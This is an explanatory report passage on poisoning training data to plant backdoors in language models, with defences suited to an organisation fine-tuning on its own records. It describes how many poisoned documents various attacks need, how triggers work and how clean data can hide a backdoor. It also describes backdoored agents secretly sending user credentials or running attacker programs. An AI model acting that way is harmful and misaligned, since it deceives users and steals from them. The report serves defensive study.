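A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor, even in a model trained on hundreds of billions of tokens. This result comes from laboratory models smaller than the leading commercial ones, and planting more complicated behaviour has so far taken much more tampered data.

### From a percentage to a number

Until 2025, researchers usually measured poisoning as a share of the training data. In 2024, for example, Zhang and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 0.1% of a model's pretraining data could plant several kinds of backdoor. If an attack's success depends on that share, larger models would be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more too.

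Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models of four sizes with a fixed number of poisoned documents. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. The table shows how much the two ways of counting differ. It uses 20 tokens of training text per parameter, as in their main tests, and their average of 1,680 tokens per poisoned document.

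| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed to reach 0.1% | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

### 72 models

The researchers trained every model from scratch and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the clean text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, which made 24 combinations. They ran each combination three times with different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

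Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short made-up tag) and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned from these documents would write normally until the tag appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, before a model has learned to answer questions.

The researchers measured the trigger's effect using perplexity, which expresses how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of one in 10, the passage has a perplexity of 10. The researchers had each model continue 300 unfamiliar texts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which the text was noticeably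 worse.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made no clear difference. Models of different sizes also picked up the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing similar numbers of poisoned documents.

The researchers tested no number of poisoned documents between 100 and 250, so the attack may start to work with fewer than 250. The length of the documents could matter as well. The comments that Graf and colleagues used to test web filters had about 40 words, so 250 of them would contain far less poisoned text than 250 of these documents.

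### Why more clean text makes so little difference

This is probably because clean text does not contain the trigger. A model learns nothing from a million extra pages about gas heaters about what should follow a made-up tag, so those pages do little to correct what it learned from the poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues add that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset any dilution.

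*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) offers a partial mathematical explanation. It analyses a classifier with a single artificial neuron. An attacker adds a pattern of strength α to a fraction π of the examples in one class and mislabels them.

If the neuron can only weigh features it already has, the pattern strength needed for a successful attack is proportional to π^(−1/2). An attacker with a share 100 times smaller then needs a pattern 10 times as strong. If the neuron can learn a new feature that detects the pattern itself, as modern networks can, the strength needed is proportional to π^(−1/4), and the same attacker needs a pattern only about 3.2 times as strong. A smaller share still makes the attack somewhat harder, so this model does not fully explain why the number of documents stayed constant in the language models.

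The percentage of poisoned data does matter to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of the training data for small language models and measured the models' perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Adding clean data lowers ε, so it should reduce this kind of damage.

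### Switching to German, and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues repeated their test with a different behaviour, in which the model switches from English to German after three invented Latin-sounding words. To save money, they resumed training from a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

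The number of poisoned examples needed rose above 250 when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment to its parameters. When they filled whole batches with poisoned examples, it took about four batches, or roughly 4,000 examples, to change the model. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. A real attacker's documents would probably be scattered through the data, so the lower figures are more relevant.

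Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor that made the model switch to German. The speed varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned data, but they had too few cases to explain why. In one test, they inserted five poisoned batches near the end of a training run of 143,000 batches, and the backdoor still worked some of the time when the run finished.

Their fine-tuning results are more relevant to the licensing authority. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the dataset grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to plant the switch to German in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned examples in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000.

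The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results. In this formula, the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. If the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker who wants 80% success needs only about 17% more poisoned examples. The researchers acknowledge that other formulas might fit the results too.

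The size of each adjustment to the model's parameters during training had a much larger effect. With 1,000 examples in total, making the adjustments 16 times smaller raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports a similarly low number for an adapter, a small add-on that customises a model without changing its original parameters. The attack succeeded 1.7% of the time with 10 poisoned examples and 100% of the time with 25. The paper's first test used only one training run for each number of poisoned examples, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

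An employee who can edit the authority's complaint files could easily change 90 of them. A complainant would find it harder to poison 90 files, because each poisoned example needs both the trigger and the reply the attacker wants the model to learn. They could put the same odd phrase in 90 letters, but the authority's staff write the replies. The attack might still work if the letters reliably led staff to give the same answer.

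### More complicated behaviour

Gibberish and unexpected German are easy to measure but would be of little use to a criminal. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more damaging behaviour in fine-tuned AI agents. When the system date reached a chosen year, the agent was meant to send the user's login credentials to an attacker without mentioning it, while still doing its normal work.

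The researchers did 161 training runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, varying the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately. They counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this threshold, and 750 failed even when they made up 49% of the data. With about 1,000 or more, the attack often succeeded. The number of poisoned examples therefore predicted success better than their share of the data, as in Souly and colleagues' tests. However, the attack needed roughly ten times as many poisoned examples as it took to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch to German.

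Results also depended heavily on chance near the threshold. Four runs with the same combination of clean and poisoned examples, differing only in their random starting points, had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A developer therefore could not assume that any particular number of poisoned examples in this range was harmless.

The closest comparison for pretraining is *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* by Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026). They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then turned them into agents using only clean data. The attack was meant to make an agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program.

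When the researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, or about 500,000 short documents, how often the attack worked depended heavily on the trigger. With an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts. With a rare string of characters, it did so on 10.5%. With only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run.

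Counting a model as compromised if it obeys the trigger at least once in 32 tries produces high percentages. A model that obeyed on only 8% of independent tries would score about 93%. The measure is still reasonable for an agent that many people use all day, because the attacker may need only one success.

Every model in this experiment trained on the same amount of text, so the results cannot separate the effect of the number of tampered documents from the effect of their share of the training data. The results suggest that 250 documents would be too few for some behaviours. They also give no sign that larger models are safer. With the file path as the trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 13.1% in a model with 600 million parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

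### How far the results apply to commercial models

The largest model that Souly and colleagues trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models. Companies also often use much more text per parameter. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter, whereas the highest ratio in Souly and colleagues' experiments was 40. The number of poisoned documents needed to change a model may also stay almost constant for larger models and higher ratios, but these experiments did not test that.

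Commercial models also go through extensive later training, which might remove a backdoor. Souly and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training their poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and similar training reduced it almost to zero in Pythia. However, these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker planted cannot choose examples this way. The backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest model remained after later training that did not target it.

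This does not mean that any particular commercial model is poisoned. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) warns against treating a controlled demonstration as evidence that a released model is malicious.

### False medical claims

An attacker can poison a model to give wrong answers to everyone without using a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced some of the text in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation and trained models on the result. Replacing 0.001% of the tokens was enough to make a model more likely to repeat medical errors.

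In the experiment with that share, researchers added 2,000 false articles about vaccines, generated with AI for about $5, to a dataset of 100 billion tokens. Harmful content in the model's answers rose by a modest 4.8%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the usual medical benchmarks, so a hospital comparing scores would not have noticed the difference.

The researchers also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The filter caught 91.9% of the harmful content, but judging from the other score they reported, about one in five of the passages it flagged were harmless.

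The study's team poisoned a copy of a dataset and trained its own models on it. NYU Langone, the New York health system where the study's senior researcher works, misleadingly describes the team as injecting misinformation into models "such as GPT-4 and LlaMA 2". The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to make up the same share of Llama 2's 2 trillion training tokens.

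That estimate relies on the older assumption that the percentage of false articles matters. If the number matters instead, 2,000 articles might be enough for Llama 2 as well. But false claims may not behave like backdoors, because a clean dataset contains many accurate pages about vaccines that train the model against the false claims, and nothing about a backdoor's made-up tag. The proportion of vaccine text that is false could therefore matter more than the number of false articles or their share of the whole dataset. To find out, researchers would have to keep the false articles fixed and vary the amount of accurate text about vaccines.

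### Has the Pravda network changed chatbots?

The most disputed possible case of data tampering outside a laboratory is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The sites attract few human readers. In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that its intended audience might be AI models.

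The next month NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of 10 chatbots. It tested each chatbot on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three kinds of prompt for each claim. The chatbots repeated the claims in about a third of the 450 answers, and 56 answers linked to the network's articles. NewsGuard concluded that the network had "infected" Western AI tools.

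Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed this in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. In their small audit of four chatbots, 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to the network's sites, usually with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references tended to appear when reliable sources had published little on the subject, a gap the researchers call a data void. They also criticised NewsGuard for not releasing its prompts and for using many designed to draw out falsehoods.

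The audits used different questions, so both sets of numbers could be accurate. NewsGuard's prompts included neutral questions, leading questions and requests from someone trying to produce disinformation. An average across all three probably overstates how much disinformation an ordinary user would see. The later audit was closer to ordinary use, but it was small.

Neither audit shows that the network changed a model's parameters. When a chatbot links to a recent article, it most likely found the article through a live web search, as with the journalist's false page about hot dogs. A better test would ask the same questions with web search switched off. Even then, the model might have learned a false claim from Russian state media or social media rather than from the Pravda sites. Only a provider could settle this, by training otherwise identical models with and without the network's pages.

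The network's size also does not show whether its articles can change a model. It publishes far more than the 250 documents used in Souly and colleagues' study, but those documents taught a model to react to a trigger. The network's articles instead make ordinary claims that other pages contradict. Developers may also filter out many of the articles as duplicates or block the sites altogether.

Data voids would be a practical problem for the licensing authority. Thousands of news sites cover the war in Ukraine, but perhaps a dozen pages discuss whether one brand of gas heater needs an inspection. If the manufacturer wrote most of those pages, a chatbot that searches the web could easily repeat the company's claims.

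### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

In their guidance of May 2025, NSA and its partner agencies suggest countering deliberately inaccurate information by adding enough clean training data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. The agencies say this works if the poisoned examples are few, and only while the model is still in training. One way to add data is to create slightly altered copies of existing examples. The agencies cite the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, for this advice.

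Souly and colleagues published results five months later that suggest the advice is a weak defence against backdoors. In their largest models, the backdoor worked even though clean tokens outnumbered poisoned ones by about 620,000 to one. In the GPT-3.5 tests, it worked even with more than 1,000 clean examples for every poisoned one. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), the International AI Safety Report also cited the 250-document result as evidence against the idea that larger datasets dilute the risk.

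The advice appears in a part of the guidance about false information, and it may work better for that problem. Accurate pages about vaccines can compete with false ones, although Alber and colleagues' models still became more harmful when 99.999% of the data was unaltered. An organisation that wants to correct false claims this way should add reliable material on the same subject, because more text on other subjects would probably do little.

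Extra data can also make the problem worse. If a developer doubles its dataset by collecting more pages from the same kinds of websites, it should expect about twice as many poisoned pages. Making altered copies of existing examples carries a similar risk, because the developer does not know which examples are poisoned and will copy those too. If 20 of the authority's 20,000 files are poisoned and it makes four altered copies of every file, it will have 100 poisoned files, more than the 50 to 90 that were enough to change GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the copies might lose the trigger, but the authority could not count on that.

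Clean examples can help hide a backdoor. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, when there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 models with a working backdoor misbehaved on no more than 2% of ordinary requests. When the poisoned examples outnumbered the clean ones, only seven of 27 misbehaved that rarely. The others often sent credentials without the trigger, so ordinary testing would have been more likely to expose them.

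The order of training may matter more than the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the beginning of fine-tuning and then continued with clean ones. After about 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate had fallen almost to zero. The authority could also train on its most trusted files last, but it has only 20,000 files, so it would have a better chance of stopping an attack by keeping poisoned files out.

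## How can an organisation check that a dataset is intact and clean?

An organisation that trains a model needs to know whether its dataset has changed since somebody approved it, and whether the data were sound at that time. Cryptographic checks can show almost conclusively whether the dataset has changed. Checking that the data were sound is much harder, because a carefully made poisoned file looks like any other, and a filter that catches every example of one attack can miss nearly all of another.

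### Government guidance and the ETSI standard

The main government guidance on securing training data dates from May 2025. The NSA wrote it with two other American agencies, CISA and the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They recommend ten practices, which fall roughly into four groups.

| Purpose | Practices |
|---|---|
| Know where data came from and whether they have changed | Use reliable sources and record provenance; check files with hashes; sign approved versions and revisions |
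| Keep unauthorised people away from the data | Use trusted computing infrastructure; classify data and control access; encrypt data; use certified storage |
| Reduce what a leak would expose | Use privacy techniques, such as replacing real names with invented ones; erase old drives securely |
| Keep up with new threats | Repeat risk assessments |

Most of these practices protect data that an organisation already trusts. Only the advice on sources directly addresses whether that trust is justified, although the agencies suggest filters and other checks for poisoned data later in the guidance.

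ETSI's standard, EN 304 223, covers the security of AI systems more broadly. Its 13 principles cover five phases of an AI system's life, from design to disposal. The standard developed from a voluntary code of practice that the British government published in January 2025. ETSI issued a first version as a technical specification that April and adopted the current version as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards.

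ETSI requires developers who train on public data to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. ETSI also recommends that they record the exact source of each item, such as a web address, and the date and time they collected it.

These details matter when somebody reports an attack. Suppose the licensing authority trains a model on 3,000 web pages about gas safety and later learns that an attacker took over one of the source websites on 10 May. If it recorded the site and date for each page it copied, it can find and remove the 14 pages it took from that site after 10 May. If it recorded only the sites, it has to discard everything from that site. If it kept no record, it cannot tell whether the attack affected its data.

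### One altered file

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, the code is 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 code as an existing one.

Suppose the authority has a training set of four complaint files. A manager approves them on 2 March, and software saves a list of their hashes. On 20 March, just before training, the software computes the hashes again and compares them with the list. The hashes in this table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

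| File | Hash on 2 March | Hash on 20 March | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint 1 | 7c1e | 7c1e | Match |
| Complaint 2 | a94b | a94b | Match |
| Complaint 3 | 05df | e261 | No match |
| Complaint 4 | 3b70 | 3b70 | Match |

In complaint 3, somebody has changed "the heater failed inspection" to "the heater passed inspection". The hashes show only that the file is different, not who changed it or which word changed. The software stops the training run, and staff compare the file with a backup to find the change.

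NSA and its partners advise organisations to abort training and audit the whole database if it fails its check. This applies even if only one word in one file has changed, because an unexplained change means that somebody gained improper access or misused the access they had, and they may have done other things too. The software should also count the files, because checking only the four names on the list will miss a fifth file that somebody has added.

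An intruder who can edit the files may also be able to edit the list. If they replace 05df with e261, complaint 3 passes the check. A digital signature prevents this. The manager has a private key, which nobody else can use, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. Signing software computes a hash of the whole list and uses the private key to turn it into a signature. On training day, other software uses the public key to check that the signature fits the list. If the intruder changes the list, the signature no longer fits, and they cannot make a new one without the private key.

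The authority also has to be sure that the public key belongs to the manager. The agencies recommend using trusted certificate authorities, which are organisations that confirm who owns a key. The agencies also want whoever revises a dataset to sign the revision, so that it is clear who made each change.

A signature does not stop the manager, who could alter a file and sign a new list. For this the agencies recommend an append-only ledger, a record to which people can add entries but in which they cannot change old ones. One way to build it is to include in each entry a hash of the entry before:

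- Entry 1: the manager approved four files on 2 March.
- Entry 2: a clerk removed a phone number from complaint 4 on 9 April; hash of entry 1.
- Entry 3: the manager approved the new version on 10 April; hash of entry 2.

If somebody later rewrites entry 1, its hash no longer matches the one in entry 2. To hide the change, they would have to rewrite every later entry too. A person who controls the entire ledger could do this. To guard against this, the authority can regularly send the latest hash to someone outside the team, such as its auditor.

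Keeping everything forever conflicts with privacy law, which may oblige the authority to delete a complainant's details. The agencies acknowledge that organisations may need to delete older material. Deletion is easier if the authority's ledger holds only hashes and descriptions of changes, and the complaints are stored elsewhere.

### A poisoned file that passes every check

The hash of complaint 2 was the same on both dates. But in February an employee had changed the complaint's outcome from "licence suspended" to "no action needed", and the manager approved the file without noticing. The hash matched because the software had computed it, a94b, from the altered version. The manager's signature is genuine and the ledger is complete, but these checks guarantee only that the authority trains on exactly the files the manager approved, including the poisoned one.

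A provenance record that goes back further could help. If it shows that somebody edited complaint 2 in February, three years after the case closed, a reviewer has a reason to check that complaint. For photographs and other media, the agencies recommend content credentials, which are cryptographically protected details of who made a file and how they edited it. They add that credentials alone cannot establish whether the content is true.

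### Harmless changes also fail

Hashes are impractical for some web datasets because websites often alter their files. A study of split-view poisoning, in which an attacker swaps the content at a listed web address, compared an image dataset from 2018 with a fresh download in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. A strict hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still online. Most of the changes were presumably innocent, because the study found almost no sign of an attack in that dataset.

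A perceptual hash is more tolerant because it describes roughly what a picture looks like, so a resized copy gives the same code or a similar one. This makes it good for handling accidental changes, but it is poor protection against deliberate ones because an attacker can design a harmful picture that matches the perceptual hash of the original.

People also use hashes incorrectly or fail to check them. One release of LAION-5B, a very large image dataset, had hashes of each web address and caption but not of the picture, so they would not have revealed a swapped picture. Two older datasets of faces had proper hashes, but only one of the six most popular download programs for each dataset checked them.

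The authority can avoid most false alarms because it controls its own files. Saving a letter in a newer version of a word processor may change the hash even if every word stays the same, and removing the complainant's name will change it. The authority should therefore convert the files to plain text and remove personal details before computing the hashes used on training day. It can keep a separate list for the originals so a later reviewer can trace each training file back to the letter it came from.

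### Choosing sources and removing duplicates

The easiest way to keep poisoned data out of a dataset is to avoid collecting them. The agencies recommend using authoritative sources wherever possible, such as an official website for the text of a law. They are more doubtful about lists of trusted websites for data gathered from the whole web, calling such judgements "ad-hoc and insufficient". The authority can examine each of the few dozen sources it needs, but the developer of a large model cannot examine millions of websites.

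Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, is standard practice for large datasets. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of one model did it in three stages:

1. They hashed each document and removed exact copies.
2. They split each remaining document into short overlapping runs of words or word pieces and used a method called MinHash to find documents that shared many of them.
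3. They counted how many words or word pieces they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one suspected duplicate into the other.

MinHash saves the developers from comparing every pair of documents. It shuffles all possible runs into a random order and records which of a document's runs comes first, then repeats this with other random orders. The chance that two documents have the same first run equals the share of their combined runs that they have in common. If two documents have the same first run in about 80 of 100 orders, they share roughly 80% of their runs and go on to the third stage. The Beam developers skipped that stage for some very long or repetitive documents to save computing time, and accepted that they would sometimes delete text that was not a duplicate.

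Deduplication stops an attacker who publishes the same page 250 times, because only one copy remains. It does little against an attacker who varies the text. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used to plant a backdoor each had a different opening and different gibberish. When Graf and colleagues added a deduplication filter to their test of poisoned web comments, the same number got through, because each comment was on a different page.

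Automatic deduplication of an organisation's own records can even do harm. The authority may have sent 200 nearly identical refusal letters because 200 applicants made the same mistake. It would be better to have the software list such groups and let a person decide how many to keep.

### Looking for files that stand out

The agencies also recommend anomaly detection, in which software looks for data points that differ statistically from the rest. This can work well against crude poisoning. In *Winter Soldier* (2025), the researchers had not tried to disguise their poisoned texts, and an ordinary text-quality filter rated all of them as low quality.

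A filter that flags text a language model predicts unusually poorly can fail completely when an attacker writes normal sentences. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested such a filter, set to flag at most 5% of clean examples. It caught 2.8% of the poisoned examples in one dataset and none in another, which is worse than flagging 5% of examples at random. It did poorly because the poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones. A defender who knew this could flag unusually predictable text instead, but would then miss cruder attacks.

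*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports similar results for training examples contributed by outsiders. The study tested three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found no poisoned examples, because the poisoned ones looked like ordinary questions and answers on the right subject.

A different approach is to examine what each example would do to the model. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, calculated the adjustment that each example would make to the model's last layer, which chooses the next word. They broke this adjustment down into 16 separate directions and measured how strong it was in each. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the shares of the total strength, the score is

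H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16.

A score of 0 means the whole adjustment points in one direction, and a score of 1 means it spreads evenly over all 16 directions. Ordinary examples tended to score low. The researchers think this is because ordinary examples mostly strengthen patterns the model already has, while a poisoned example has to preserve normal behaviour and also connect the trigger to a new response.

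The method found every poisoned example in all 16 tests, which combined four question-and-answer datasets with four kinds of attack. None of the attacks worked on models trained on the remaining data. However, the method also discarded clean data. Judging by the scores that Zhao and colleagues report for one dataset, only a little over half of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it removed about 9% of the clean ones.

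These tests were easier in some ways than the authority's situation. Every attack made the model tell users to click on a malicious link, which is a conspicuous behaviour. At least 1% of the examples in each test dataset were poisoned, whereas 90 bad files among the authority's 20,000 would be 0.45%. The tests also used Llama 2 7B, an older model that anyone can download. The method needs access to a model's parameters, so the authority could not run it on a commercial model that it fine-tunes through a provider's service.

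*TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter for pictures with captions that found at least 90% of the poison in each of 19 datasets. Three older filters found 7%, 37% and 47% on average. *SAGE* works on small pictures and compares each one with a few examples that an expert has confirmed as clean or poisoned.

| Source | Data | Poison found | Good data lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Text | 2.8% in one dataset, 0% in another | Up to 5% |
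| Zhao and colleagues | Text | 100% | About 9% in one group of tests |
| *TraceGuard* | Pictures with captions | At least 90% | Up to 16.2% |
| *SAGE* | Pictures | At least 96% for attacks without a trigger | Less than 2% of the dataset |

The percentages cannot be used to rank the methods because they come from different attacks. They show how much the result depends on the attack, which a real defender does not know in advance.

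People checking the data can also miss poisoned examples. SAGE cites an experiment in which 48 professional annotators inspected pictures from 16 kinds of attack and missed more than 86% of the poisoned pictures whose labels were correct. This is also a problem for filters that need a set of examples known to be clean. According to research cited in the same paper, five such filters stopped working when less than 1% of their "clean" examples were poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing when a single picture among 100 was poisoned.

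An imperfect filter can still stop an attack, because an attack needs a minimum number of poisoned examples. Suppose 90 of the authority's 20,000 files are poisoned, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean files. It flags 81 poisoned files and about 1,000 clean ones. The nine poisoned files that remain are probably too few to plant a simple backdoor, since changing GPT-3.5 Turbo took 20 or more. But the authority then has to either check almost 1,100 flagged files, of which only one in 13 is poisoned, or discard them all.

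NSA and its partners write that it is impractical for now to prescribe exactly how developers should filter malicious data out of web-scale datasets, and they call this filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

### Checking whether other sources agree

An organisation can also check whether several sources contain the same data. The agencies suggest that a developer could trust a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to tamper with many of them. The developer has to count the websites before removing duplicates, because the count depends on those duplicates.

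Counting how many sources make a claim works badly when one person controls many websites, or when few people have written about a subject, such as a single brand of gas heater. It would also exclude true information that only one reliable source has published, such as a new safety notice.

The authority can do a better version of this check on its own records. The outcome in every complaint file should also appear in the licensing register, and perhaps in meeting minutes or a letter to the applicant. An employee who altered complaint 2 in the training folder would probably not have changed the register as well. Software can compare 20,000 outcomes in minutes, and the comparison doesn't require any knowledge of triggers. It would miss matching changes made by an employee who can edit both systems, and files in which the outcome is right but the reasoning is false.

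### Rewriting every example

A developer can have a language model rewrite every training example instead of searching for the poisoned ones, in the hope that rewriting destroys whatever the attacker put there. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, tested a version in which software searches a collection of trusted examples for those most similar to each training example and gives them to the rewriting model as a guide. The developer then trains only on the rewritten text.

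Halloran and Bhatt tested this against five kinds of backdoor, using four models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often the trigger made a model give a harmful answer.

| Defence | Average success of the attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 74.6% |
| Rewriting without trusted examples | 40.2% |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | 30.7% |

Rewriting therefore helped considerably, but the backdoors still worked almost a third of the time. With trusted examples, the rate ranged from 16.5% to 44.6% across models. The researchers prove mathematically that trusted examples make a harmless rewrite more likely, but this does not guarantee that any particular rewrite is harmless.

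They also tested poison without a trigger, which made models more willing to help with harmful requests in general. The largest model agreed to 2.1% of such requests before the attack and 72% after it. Rewriting with trusted examples reduced this to 33.4%, which is still about 16 times the original rate.

The extra time was modest. In one test, rewriting, training and using the model took 6.5 minutes instead of 4.7. Across seven standard tests of ability, average scores did not fall for any of the four models.

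Those tests would not reveal changes in legal meaning, which matter more to a licensing authority. If a rewriting model turns "you must stop using the heater" into "you should stop using the heater", the letter still reads well but no longer gives an order. The authority would have to check that the rewritten text kept the original dates, duties and legal references. It would also need to trust the rewriting model, which somebody else trained, and the collection of trusted examples.

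Rewriting a text is least useful when the poison is in its meaning. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, about two thirds of false claims survived rewriting. Draganov and colleagues studied a subtler attack, in which the data taught models a hidden preference for a particular person, religion or country. None of the filters whose detection rate they measured caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filter was a language model told exactly how the attack worked. The same kinds of filter caught all the examples of a standard backdoor. Paraphrasing usually weakened the planted preference but did not reliably remove it.

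This attack would be hard for an outsider to use against the authority. Most of Draganov and colleagues' datasets consisted entirely of poisoned examples, and the effect depended on the proportion of poisoned examples as well as their number. Someone who can alter 90 files in 20,000 controls less than half a per cent of the data, whereas a stranger who offers the authority a complete training set could control all of it. The authority should therefore be much more suspicious of a donated training set than of its own archive, even if the donated set passes every filter.

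### A routine for an organisation's own records

The authority does not need most of these tools to fine-tune one model on its complaint files. A proportionate routine could look like this:

1. Copy the files into a separate training area that only a few people can edit. ETSI requires developers to keep private training data in such dedicated environments. Record where each file came from, when somebody copied it, and whether staff or an outsider wrote the text.
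2. Compare the outcomes with the licensing register and investigate every difference.
3. Have software list groups of near-identical files, as well as unusual phrases that appear in several files and always lead to the same outcome. A simple backdoor needs repetition of this kind.
4. Have two people read a random sample and everything the software flagged. At least one of them should know the subject well enough to notice a false statement about heaters.
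5. Convert the files to their final form, compute the hashes and have a manager sign the list. Give a copy of the list to someone outside the project.
6. Check the files and the signature immediately before training. If a file has changed, disappeared or turned up unexpectedly, stop and find out why.
7. Keep the last approved version, so that there is something to go back to, and repeat the checks whenever anyone adds files.

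In step 4, the chance of sampling a poisoned file depends on the sample size. If 90 of 20,000 files are poisoned, a random sample of 200 has about a 59% chance of including at least one of them. The chance rises to 95% with a sample of about 660. The reviewer also has to recognise the poisoned file, so a sample with no suspicious files is only weak evidence that the rest are clean.

A signed list is enough for a single project with a single manager. An append-only ledger is worth the trouble when several teams keep changing the same data, or when the authority retrains its model every month. Filters that examine a model's parameters make sense only for organisations with specialists to run them.

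The authority could also use fewer files. If it picks 2,000 of the 20,000 at random, it can expect to include about nine of the 90 poisoned files, and an attacker cannot know which ones. The model may write slightly worse letters, but two people could read all 2,000 files in a few weeks.

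## Can tampering be detected after a model has been trained?

Testers can sometimes detect tampering in a finished model, but usually only if they have the model's files and some idea of what the attacker planted. In laboratory tests, researchers have found most of the simple backdoors they looked for, but the same methods can do much worse on weaker or more complicated backdoors. Customers who can access a model only through a provider's website or API can use very few of these methods.

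### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Ordinary tests miss a backdoor because they rarely contain its trigger, and making them larger hardly helps. If one application in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,000 applications has about a 1% chance of including it.

Standard benchmarks can also miss tampering. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, producing about 800 poisoned versions. Across four benchmarks, the poisoned models' average scores were within about 2.5% of those of models fine-tuned on the same data without the poison.

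Scores on one of the four benchmarks, TruthfulQA, shifted by up to 10%. They fell in models that the researchers had trained to stop refusing harmful requests, and rose in models trained to write negatively. The researchers suggest watching for such shifts, but they could measure them only because they had an untampered version of each model to compare against, which defenders rarely have in practice.

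### Gradual change and abrupt change

Data drift occurs when the data an AI system receives in use changes over time from the data it learned from. For example, the licensing authority might train a model on complaints about gas heaters, then receive more and more complaints about heat pumps. The model's answers would get worse even though nobody had attacked it.

According to 2025 guidance from NSA and its partner agencies, gradual change is more likely to be drift, while sudden, large change is more likely to be poisoning, because attackers often want a large effect quickly.

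The rule is most useful for a system that keeps learning. Suppose the authority retrains its model every month on staff ratings, and after one retraining the share of "no inspection" recommendations for one manufacturer jumps from 10% to 60%. The authority should then check that month's ratings first.

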